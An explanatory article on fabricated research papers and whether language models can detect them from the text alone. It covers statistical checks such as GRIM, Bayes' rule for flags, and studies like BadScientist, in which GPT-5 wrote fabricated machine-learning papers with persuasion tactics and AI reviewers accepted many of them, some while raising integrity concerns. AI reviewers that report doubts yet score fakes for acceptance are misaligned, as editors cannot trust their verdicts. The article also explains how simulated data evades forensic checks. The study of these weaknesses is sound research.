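# Fabricated academic papers and whether language models can detect them without web search

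## What a fabricated paper is and what it means to judge one without search

A fabricated paper is a document in academic form that reports data, experiments or sources that do not exist. It may describe patients whom nobody treated, a survey that nobody ran or, in one case, an eye disease that does not exist. Some fabricated papers are the work of a single author, and others come from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or authorship of them. Editors and referees have dealt with both for years. The same problem now arises when someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise, review or cite a paper. The model often has only the text to work from. A closed-book judgement is a verdict based only on the document and the model's own memory, with no search or other tool. External verification means checking the document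 against an outside source, such as a publication index, an institution or the raw data.

### What a fabricated paper is not

The US health department's rule on research misconduct, HHS (2024), defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and it excludes honest error from misconduct. An honest but wrong paper can mislead readers as badly as a fabricated one, but it reports work that somebody did, and readers often cannot see that difference in the text. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a checklist for finding untrustworthy randomised trials but warn against using it as a test for fraud, because a reader generally cannot rule out an honest mistake big enough to invalidate the result.

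A real paper can also contain hallucinated references, which are citations to works that do not exist, usually generated by a language model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. This does not show whether the operations took place. Review articles are a borderline case because they have no data beyond their sources. If most of those sources are invented, the review is a fabricated paper too.

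A paper is not fabricated just because a language model helped write it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of such help by December 2025. For astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the 2025 share at 54%, give or take 8 points. Almost all the astronomers who declared using a language model said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing.

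Journals retract papers for many reasons besides fabrication. The *Retraction guidelines* (2019) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) also list major error and plagiarism as grounds. The 2025 revision adds unverifiable authorship, paper-mill fraud and undisclosed AI involvement, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A fabricated paper may also stand for years before it is retracted, or never be retracted. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore caution against using retraction status to decide which papers count as fabricated when testing a detection method.

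### Credibility markers and what they cost to forge

A credibility marker is a feature that makes a document look trustworthy. Most common ones are strings of characters that a forger can type.

| Marker | Cost to forge | What the text can show | What settles it outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author names | None, even for a real person's name | Very little | The named person; a researcher-identifier record |
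| Affiliations | None | Whether the institution suits the topic | The institution |
| Funding | None | Very little | The funder's list of grants |
| Ethics approval | None | Only that a statement is missing | The ethics committee |
| DOI | None for an invented one; a real one needs a publisher to register it | Only whether the format is right | Following the link and comparing the record |
| Journal style | Minutes, with a language model | Everything, but it proves nothing | The journal's own site |
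| Sample sizes | Low; the numbers must agree throughout | Totals that do not add up, implausible recruitment | Trial registration, raw data |
| Confidence intervals | Low; they must fit the other statistics | Arithmetical errors | Raw data |
| References | Low; a forger can copy genuine ones | Duplicates, poor fit with the argument | A publication index |

The DOI, or digital object identifier, is probably the marker that readers most often overrate. It is a permanent link to a document, and Crossref, which registers most of them, calls it "a tool, not a badge of honor". *A surge of AI-driven publications* recounts a case in which a predatory journal published an AI-generated article, with a valid DOI, under the name of a well-known academic who had neither written nor submitted it. A checker can instead compare the paper with the record behind the link, which can hold author identifiers,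 affiliations, funding sources and references, as Korzec explains in *Scholarly records in Crossref*.

A reader can check a paper's numbers against one another. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) lists older forensic tools that work this way, including GRIM, which tests whether a reported mean is possible, and statcheck, which recomputes test statistics and p-values. Eleven of the 21 checks in the INSPECT-SR list concern results, and a reader can attempt ten of those with only the paper. The three checks on retractions and other notices require outside records, as does comparing a trial with its registration. First-time users of the list took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

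### How a language model reaches a verdict

Developers train language models to produce probable sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model is asked whether a paper is genuine, its answer is also such a sequence, and it depends on the text the model is given and on its parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training. The text may contain a contradiction or an impossible number. Parametric knowledge may include the fact that no trial in the field has recruited as many patients as the paper reports. According to *LLM-REVal* (2025), it is inherently hard to determine at review time whether a finding is fabricated unless there is an explicit contradiction or factual error.

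A language model can't look up a paper in its parametric knowledge as it could in a library catalogue. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that nothing in the training restricts a model to true claims, or even to claims that occurred in its source material. Its example is Galactica, whose training data included some 48 million scientific papers, reference works and related items. Galactica still produced false claims and fabricated references in an authoritative tone, and its makers withdrew the public demonstration soon after release.

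A model's training data also ends at a cutoff date, so a genuine paper published the following month is as unfamiliar to the model as a fabricated one. A model that rejected every paper it did not recognise would reject all genuine papers published after its cutoff.

With a search tool, a model can compare a paper against retrieved sources instead of relying on memory. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design for checking references. The program extracts the bibliographic fields of each citation, retrieves the closest real papers, and scores how well the title, authors and venue match. It then grades the citation as trustworthy, partially supported or likely fabricated. Its few misses were fabricated citations that closely resembled a single real paper. A deep research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report. Even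 then, confirming that a cited work exists is far easier than confirming that someone ran the experiment in the paper that cites it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 manuscripts, of which 50 are fabricated. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |

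The true positive rate is the share of fabricated items that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. The base rate, the share of fabricated items among all the items, is 5%. Those figures sound respectable, and yet of the 135 flagged manuscripts only 40 are fabricated. That proportion, 30%, is the detector's precision. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and F1 combines the two:

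F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.43 for the fabricated class and 0.94 for the genuine class, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.69. Accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% a detector would get by labeling every paper genuine.

The same detector's precision changes with the base rate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that 26% of the randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were problematic, a category that includes serious honest error. At that base rate, 74% of the items flagged by the detector in the table would be correctly flagged. In a test on equal numbers of real and fake papers, its precision would be 89%. Neither figure is a good guide to its precision at a journal where fakes are rare.

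### From SCIgen to ChatGPT

Computer-generated papers predate today's language models. In 2005 three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, spent a week or two writing SCIgen, a program that slots computer-science jargon into hand-written sentence patterns and adds graphs, figures and citations. The WMSCI conference accepted one of its papers without review, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, and rejected another, according to the students' own page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*. Other people then published SCIgen papers as real research. In February 2014 Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* reported that the publishers Springer and IEEE were removing some 120 of them, which Cyril Labbé, a researcher in Grenoble, had pointed out. The text was nonsense, and software could detect it easily.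 Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, counted 1,539 different words per 10,000 in SCIgen's output against 2,178 in real computer science papers, and found that its sentences averaged 13.7 words against 17.3. Differences in word frequency were enough to group the fakes separately. Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts*, separated them more clearly by matching longer phrases, and Amancio (2015), in *Comparing the topological properties of real and artificially generated scientific manuscripts*, reached at least 89% accuracy from the network of which words stand next to which. A later screening, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, still found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, 197 of them on sale or on display with no warning. It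 estimated their prevalence in computing at 75 per million. At that rarity, only about one in 1,700 flags from the detector in the table above would be correct, which would make it useless. The detector used in the screening achieved 83.6% precision, presumably because SCIgen's fixed grammar produces wording that human authors almost never use.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, Májovský, Černý and colleagues (2023) used a language model to fabricate a coherent paper. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3 with a training cutoff of September 2021, to suggest a neurosurgical trial that *PLOS Medicine* might accept. It proposed deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression. Within about an hour, given general prompts such as requests for more length, it had written the whole article, with 1,992 words and 17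 citations in the journal's format. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist and a statistician from the team reviewed it. Eight of the 17 citations were flawed: four pointed to works that do not exist, two did not fit their context, one had a wrong DOI and one was a duplicate. The article gave no ethics approval number or trial registration, and the means in one table differed from those in the results section. The psychiatrist remarked that the largest comparable studies had only 25 patients and no placebo group, which would have made this trial groundbreaking. All three reviewers knew the article was fake, so the exercise shows how good the forgery was but not how often experts would catch one. Of two tools for recognising AI-written text, one gave a 48% probability that the article was AI-written, and OpenAI's own classifier returned "unclear". The team also had ChatGPT review the article. It listed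 sensible strengths and weaknesses, including the single-centre design and short follow-up, but the team did not ask it whether the trial had taken place.

### Why the older tells have faded

SCIgen had a small vocabulary because it drew on a fixed set of hand-written patterns, a limit that language models don't have. One more prompt would have fixed several faults in the 2023 article, such as its brevity and the missing ethics number. Other giveaways were copied in by accident. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) mentions published papers that still contained "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. A forger who rereads the manuscript once will delete that, along with any tortured phrases, the odd synonyms that paraphrasing software substitutes for technical terms.

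A telltale sign also becomes less reliable once it is widely known. In March and April 2024, several studies named words that had become suspiciously common in papers since ChatGPT's release. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that the frequency of several of the best-known words changed abruptly at that time, as authors stopped using them. Forensic tools for statistics remain powerful where their assumptions hold, but *TAB-AUDIT* notes that they were not designed for papers that a model generates in full, including the tables. Detectors of machine-written prose can lose accuracy once a person edits the text.

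Genuine papers have changed the most. Holzwarth and colleagues took 379 words that became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release and compared their frequency with the trend from 2018 to 2022. For instance, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, AI must have edited at least a quarter of all abstracts (0.17/0.67). Larger sets of words raise the estimate to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. Anyone who took AI-sounding prose as a sign of fabrication would now suspect most of the biomedical literature. They would also suspect authors from some countries far more than others, since the estimate for 2025 as a whole was 85% of papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the UK.

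## What the text alone can and cannot establish

Once a forger has removed the stylistic signs of fabrication, a model without web search has to rely on what the paper reports. If the paper contradicts itself or known facts, for instance by describing a drug trial that took place years before the drug existed, it contains either a fabrication or an error. A paper without such faults is harder to judge, because an honest author or a careful forger could have written it.

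### The argument from indistinguishability

1. A closed-book judge has only the text and its own memory to go on.
2. Take any report that an honest author would write after running a study. A forger could write the same report, word for word, without running it.
3. A judge has the same grounds for a verdict on both reports. If it passes the honest one it must pass the forged one, and if it rejects the forged one it must reject the honest one.
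4. So no closed-book judge can be right about both, and a consistent text cannot show that the study took place.

A model may give different answers to the same question, but that variation is unrelated to whether the study happened. A more capable model would find contradictions that a weaker one missed, but if the text is consistent, it still couldn't tell from the text alone whether the study happened. Human referees have the same limitation when they work only from the manuscript.

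The argument applies to reports of events, such as patients treated or surveys answered, but not to papers in which the text is itself the result. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it. Publishing the factors of a very large number also proves the claim, since anyone can multiply them and nobody could have guessed them.

The argument also concerns what a forger could write, and many write something less convincing. In practice, a feature of the text is evidence if fabricated and genuine papers have it at different rates. If it appears in 30% of fabricated papers and 10% of genuine ones, finding it triples the odds that a paper is fabricated. Statisticians call this factor of three the likelihood ratio. A feature equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and is not evidence.

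Careless forgery leaves features that strongly distinguish fake papers from real ones. Amancio, who separated SCIgen papers from real ones by their word networks, also lists simpler rules from earlier work. One treats a paper as fake if the keywords in its title and abstract seldom recur in the body. Another is based on how real papers usually mention keywords from the titles of the works they cite. A paper written by a current language model would probably pass both checks without special instructions.

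Consistency can be hard to fake. Someone who invents a five-year trial at twelve hospitals has to make the dropouts, ages, doses and side effects agree across every table. A long, detailed report with no inconsistencies is therefore modest evidence that someone did the research. That evidence weakens as software makes it easier to keep invented data consistent.

### Vigilance about the source and about the content

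People face the same difficulty whenever someone tells them something they cannot check. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. It distinguishes vigilance about the source, which is considering whether the speaker is competent and honest, from vigilance about the content, which is considering whether the claim is believable whoever makes it. Whether a claim is believable in this sense depends on whether it contradicts itself and how well it fits what the listener already believes.

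A model without web search has very little independent information about a paper's source, since a forger can choose nearly every credibility marker in the text. The model's training data helps a little. It may establish that a hospital exists and treats such patients, but not that the named surgeon ran this study there. Sperber and colleagues point out that people can appear trustworthy whether or not they are. Even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds, and a speaker has less control over their face than an author has over a title page.

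The content is hard to judge because a surprising claim may be true. When a claim conflicts with a listener's background beliefs, the listener has to give up one or the other. In an example from *Epistemic Vigilance*, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Scientists look for results that conflict with existing beliefs, because a finding that everyone expected is less worth publishing. The psychiatrist who read the invented brain-stimulation trial of 2023 said that it would have been groundbreaking, but a real breakthrough would have drawn the same remark.

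Sperber and colleagues describe peer review and professional certification as vigilance that institutions carry out. Vigilance toward the content and vigilance toward its source mix there too. Reviewers are supposed to judge only the content, but the authors' reputation often influences them.

### Two checks on the numbers

Some checks on content need only arithmetic. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduce theirs with a spoof study of whether drinking Kool-Aid makes people readier to believe that pigs can fly. Twenty-eight participants drink it and answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the spoof gives their mean answer as 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total of the 28 answers must be a whole number too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, which makes 145 and 146 the only candidates:

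145 / 28 = 5.1786, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.2143, which rounds to 5.21

The mean of 28 whole-number answers cannot be 5.19. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks for impossible means like this one. Granularity is the gap between one possible mean and the next. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a forger who picks a mean at random has about a 28% chance of passing. With 75 answers, a single random mean has a 75% chance of passing, but six have only an 18% chance of all passing. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test no longer works. Percentages printed to one decimal place can be tested in samples of up to 1,000.

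Papers by honest authors often fail the test. Brown and Heathers took 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and found 71 they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections. Authors who had invented their data would presumably have been less willing to share it, so these nine articles do not rule out fabrication in the other 12. But about half of the testable articles failed, so the test cannot identify fabricated articles by itself.

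A single missing answer can make a correct mean fail the test. If one of the 28 participants had skipped the question, a mean of 5.19 would be possible, since 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The test is valid only if the reader knows how many people answered that question and that every answer was a whole number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) illustrates common misuses with examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

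An impossible mean is stronger evidence of invention when it reproduces the printed test statistic exactly. Authors normally calculate the statistic from unrounded data, so recalculating it from the rounded means often gives a slightly different value. An exact match suggests that the author may have typed made-up means into an online calculator. In the Kool-Aid spoof, both printed means are impossible, and together with the printed standard deviations they give exactly the printed t statistic of 3.56.

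The width of a confidence interval allows a similar check. A 95% confidence interval shows how far sampling error could plausibly have moved an estimate. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested language models on claims that included a customer retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers, with an interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple proportion, the interval follows from the rate and the sample size:

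standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088

95% interval = 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.0088 = 0.733 to 0.767

The interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, but the stated one is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so one that narrow would require about 8 million customers. Given only the claim, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that the interval was 50 to 60 times too narrow.

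### Why simulated data would pass

Both checks catch an author who makes up the summary figures directly, but not one who makes up the data and then analyses it properly. To fake the Kool-Aid study, a forger could have a program draw 28 whole numbers between 1 and 7 and calculate their mean. That mean is a whole number divided by 28, so it passes GRIM automatically. To fake the retention study, the forger could simulate 2,400 customers who each stay with a probability of 75%. Standard software would return an interval about 3.5 points wide. The p-values and percentages would also agree, since all would come from the same dataset.

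Simulating data takes a few lines of code, which a language model can write. Simulated data may still look wrong to a specialist. For example, patients might drop out at exactly the same rate in every hospital, or two measurements that normally rise together might be unrelated. Spotting such flaws requires knowing how real data in the field behave, and a forger who also knows this can avoid them.

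### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged paper is fabricated. Suppose that 1% of papers are fabricated, and that a detector working from the text has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. These numbers are invented, and the detector is better than the one in the earlier example. Then:

P(fabricated | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 = 15%

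Suppose someone also looks up each flagged paper in a publication index that has no record of 95% of fabricated papers and 2% of genuine ones. The table shows the results of both steps for 10,000 papers.

| | Fabricated | Genuine | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged from the text | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged and missing from the index | 85.5 | 9.9 | 90% |

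The flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 (0.90/0.05), and the missing record multiplies them again by 47.5 (0.95/0.02). The missing record is the stronger evidence, but without the flag it would raise the probability of fabrication to only 32%.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given the paper's status. Among genuine papers, those that the detector flags must be no more likely than the others to be missing from the index, and the same must hold among fabricated papers. That may well be false, because a paper from last week may look odd to a model due to its new topic and may also not be in the index yet. If 10% of the wrongly flagged papers were missing from the index instead of 2%, the final figure would fall from 90% to 63%.

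The 95% figure also holds only if hardly any of the fabricated papers reached a journal. A paper-mill article in an indexed journal has a record like any other article, so looking it up would make it seem more likely to be genuine.

### What a failure to recall is worth

If a model cannot look a paper up in an index, failing to recall it is usually weak evidence of fabrication, because the model will also fail to recall many obscure genuine papers. Suppose a model recalls one genuine paper in five and no fabricated ones. Failing to recall a paper then multiplies the odds of fabrication by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises a probability of 1% to just over 1.2%. For papers published after the training cutoff, it does not change the odds at all. It is stronger evidence if the paper would be famous if genuine, such as a trial that supposedly changed the treatment of heart attacks ten years ago. Recalling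 a paper does not prove that it is genuine, since the training data may include published fabricated papers.

The gap between a model's training cutoff and the present is often long. *BlindToChange* (2026) appeared in October, but the latest cutoff that providers reported for the models it tested was January of that year. Cutoffs are also imprecise. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated cutoffs from questions about dated events and found one or two in most models, but three in Mixtral-8x22B.

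Models differ in how they handle questions about events after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of these questions, while the small model Gemma 3-4B declined only 13% and attempted the rest. Such attempts can be less accurate. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o checked claims from before 2024 with 70% accuracy and a later set with 49%.

Without web search, a model can mistake something real for a fake. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how Wired asked chatbots about the American capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened. ChatGPT, whose model had a cutoff of September 2024, replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web when asked the same question and answered correctly.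 The model is unlikely to have changed in two days, so CJR blames the system's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how often this happens with news. They assembled 195 sets of five short passages, with four in each set from genuine market news and one from a fabricated article. Four models judged each passage by itself, without search. All the news was from 2026, and the models had earlier answered "unknown" to all of about 20 questions on dated events from that year. The last column below is the rate for fabricated passages divided by the rate for genuine ones.

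| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 1.5 |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 2.1 |

The models caught 98% of the fakes but also flagged nearly half of the real news. If 1% of the passages were fabricated, only about 2% of the flagged ones would be fabricated.

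The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one passage in each set was fabricated, picking the right one in 94% of the sets, against 20% for guessing. The fakes therefore differed from real news in ways the models could detect, and the models' verdicts on individual passages were poor because they flagged passages too readily. Some of the difference may be in the prose, since software for detecting machine-written text placed about a third of the fabricated stock-market articles outside its range for genuine news. Someone judging a single paper does not have a set known to contain exactly one fake, though a full paper gives a model more to check than a short news passage.

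Models make the same mistake with references to academic papers. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty or invented ones from real manuscripts and public databases, and checked them against scholarly records. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of the fakes but also flagged 1,380 of the genuine references, or 48%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The collection was not limited to recent work, so the training cutoff is unlikely to explain all of these false alarms. *CiteAudit* also counts a real paper cited with the wrong author or venue as a fake, and a model that is too strict about such details would reject correct references too.

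## Experiments in which models review fabricated manuscripts

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models review complete manuscripts that report invented research. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers with no experiments behind them, and three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers from the text alone. Under the most successful strategy and the looser of two acceptance thresholds, the panel accepted 82% of the fabricated papers.

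### How BadScientist worked

GPT-5 proposed 25 topics typical of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote four papers per topic in each of six settings. Five settings each used one persuasion tactic: extraordinary results, flattering comparisons with rival methods, apparent statistical rigour, polished presentation, or a mathematical proof with a hidden flaw. The sixth combined all five. The team left out forged credentials and hidden instructions to the reviewer, so the panel could judge the papers only on their content and presentation.

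Each reviewer gave an overall score, and the panel's score was the average of the three. Models and human referees may use the scoring scale differently, so the team set its acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, whose scores and outcomes are public. At a threshold of 7, the panel accepted roughly the same share of real submissions as the conference did, 31.7%. The looser threshold was 6.667, and real papers that scored at least that much had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance by the human referees. If every reviewer gives a whole number, the thresholds are totals of 21 and 20, so they differ by one point from one reviewer.

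The panel accepted papers with extraordinary results most often, at 67% under the stricter threshold and 82% under the looser one. It accepted 52% and 69% of papers that combined all five strategies. Papers that used one of the other strategies alone also did somewhat worse than those with extraordinary results. At the stricter threshold, the panel accepted papers with extraordinary results about twice as often as real ICLR submissions. By the team's error bound, setting a threshold from 200 submissions could put the acceptance rate off by about 11 points, far too little to explain the gap. Among the reviewers, o4-mini was the most generous, GPT-4.1 mostly gave 6s and 7s, and o3's scores varied the most.

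The published abstracts of *BadScientist* give different figures for the highest acceptance rate. The 2025 abstract gives 82.0%, which the detailed results support for one strategy at the looser threshold. The ACL conference published the paper in July 2026, and the abstract on its page gives 18% (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). None of the acceptance rates in the 2025 version is 18%, but 18 is 100 minus 82, so the ACL abstract may give the rejection rate by mistake. A revised experiment could also explain the change, but a copying error seems more likely, since the abstract on the NeurIPS conference site has no number after "up to".

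### Reviewers who raised a concern and accepted anyway

The team also had GPT-5 read the reviews and record which ones raised a concern about the paper's integrity. At least one reviewer raised one for 39.5% of the papers with extraordinary results and 51.7% of those that combined all the strategies. For papers relying on statistical display, presentation or a flawed proof, the share was between 30% and 34%. Most of these concerns came from o3. GPT-4.1 raised one for only 2% to 8% of papers in most settings.

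Many reviewers who raised a concern still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance, which Jiang and colleagues call a concern-acceptance conflict. The table shows how often this happened, as a share of the papers each reviewer flagged.

| Strategy | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary results | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Flattering comparisons | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Statistical display | 52% | 100% | 75% |
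| Immaculate presentation | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Flawed proof | 41% | 72% | 33% |
| All combined | 30% | 100% | 57% |

GPT-4.1 flagged so few papers that its 75% may mean three out of four. o3 accepted between a quarter and a half of the papers it had doubts about, and its figures rest on more cases. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. A human referee might also note that the code is missing and recommend acceptance, expecting the authors to supply it. But a concern that the results are invented should override all the paper's apparent merits, and an overall score that blends novelty, clarity and soundness lets those merits offset the concern.

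Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conference should not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would stop only some of the fakes. Among the papers with extraordinary results, the panel accepted 67% at the stricter threshold and flagged 39.5%, so even if every flagged paper had been among the accepted ones, about 27% of these fakes would have been accepted without a flag. The harm to honest authors is harder to estimate, because the researchers give no rate of integrity concerns for genuine papers in the main experiment.

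### Asking the models to look for fabrication

The team did not tell the reviewers in the main experiment to look for fabrication. In a second experiment, the team combined 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and asked for an explicit verdict on whether each was fabricated. In one version the model wrote a normal review along with its verdict, and in the other it gave only the verdict.

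| Model | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and verdict | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Verdict only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and verdict | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Verdict only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and verdict | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. When o3 wrote a review as well as checking for fabrication, it flagged about four in five of the fabricated papers, but also almost half of the genuine ones. It was therefore 1.8 times as likely to flag a fabricated paper as a genuine one, so if 1% of submissions were fabricated, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 detected none of the fabricated papers when they also wrote reviews. When they didn't write reviews, o4-mini flagged genuine papers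 more often than fabricated ones, and GPT-4.1 flagged 12 fabricated papers and six genuine ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The wording of the task makes these results harder to interpret. The models had to label each paper as AI-fabricated or not, but the instructions described the job as detecting AI-generated content, which is a different task. GPT-5 wrote all 50 fakes, so o3 may have been recognising machine prose in some of them. Some of the genuine authors had probably used AI too, which could account for part of o3's false positive rate.

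Asking for a verdict did not make the reviews stricter either. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, almost entirely because of o3, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, since half of the test papers were genuine. But if the 86% covers all 100 papers, the reviewers must have raised concerns about at least 36 of the 50 genuine ones, which would make the concerns of little use to an editor.

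### Why adding reviewers does not remove a shared error

Conferences use several referees because one may be careless or unusually harsh. Suppose that a paper deserves a score of q, that every reviewer overrates it by the same amount b, and that each reviewer m also makes an individual error eₘ, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Then:

score of reviewer m = q + b + eₘ

average of M reviewers = q + b + (e₁ + … + e_M)/M

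If the individual errors are independent, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so it shrinks as the panel grows. The shared error b stays the same size.

For example, if a fabricated paper deserves a 3 and reviewers have a shared error of 4.5 points and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score is 7.5. With normally distributed errors and an acceptance threshold of 7, the chance of wrongly accepting the paper rises from 69% with one reviewer to 81% with three and 94% with ten.

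Jiang and colleagues prove a more general version of the first half of this argument. If the reviewers err independently, the panel's score is likely to be close to the average score the same reviewers would give over many attempts, even if that average is wrong. They confirm this with 5,000 simulated papers, where going from one reviewer to three cut the variance to about a third.

Real models probably share errors. *BadScientist* used models from one company both to write the fake papers and as all three reviewers. Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by human experts. In that study, 45 scientists judged the AI reviewers, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to be good critics, and those two were statistically indistinguishable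 from the top-rated human on each paper. But the overlap in the points raised was 21.0% between two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between two humans. Some of the shared points must be correct, so the overlap does not directly measure shared error, but it does mean that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second human would.

### What BadScientist leaves out

The acceptance rates don't show how much the fabrication affected the reviewers' decisions. Measuring that would require GPT-5 to also write up real experiments on the same topics in the same persuasive style. If the panel had accepted 67% of those papers too, it would not have been distinguishing them from the fabricated ones, whereas a rate of 90% would have meant it was detecting some difference. The 50 ICLR submissions in the detection test are a weak substitute because they also differ from the fabricated papers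 in topic, author and style. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) used a closer match, pairing 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics.

The experiment also had no human referees. Referees who read only the manuscript would face the same limit as the models, and some of the papers might have fooled them too. The flawed proofs are an exception, because a careful reader could find the flaw in the text. At least one model reviewer raised an integrity concern about roughly a third of those papers. A reviewer could also have reported the flaw as an ordinary mistake, which might not count as an integrity concern. However, a reviewer that accepted a paper despite a broken proof failed to read it carefully enough, and better models could correct that.

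Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, solved the matching problem by comparing automatic reviews of papers with reviews of altered copies of the same papers. They altered the research logic so that results, interpretations and claims no longer fitted together. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews across a range of reviewing systems. Such inconsistencies are the main evidence available to a model judging a paper without web search.

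*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with a human evaluator at finding contradictions in the full text of published papers about microbes and cancer. The human had identified 13 contradictions. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and they found only one of the 13. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human had missed, but it reported two more that it had invented or misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in one answer by reporting that the numbers in a subgroup did not add up and then adding them up correctly.

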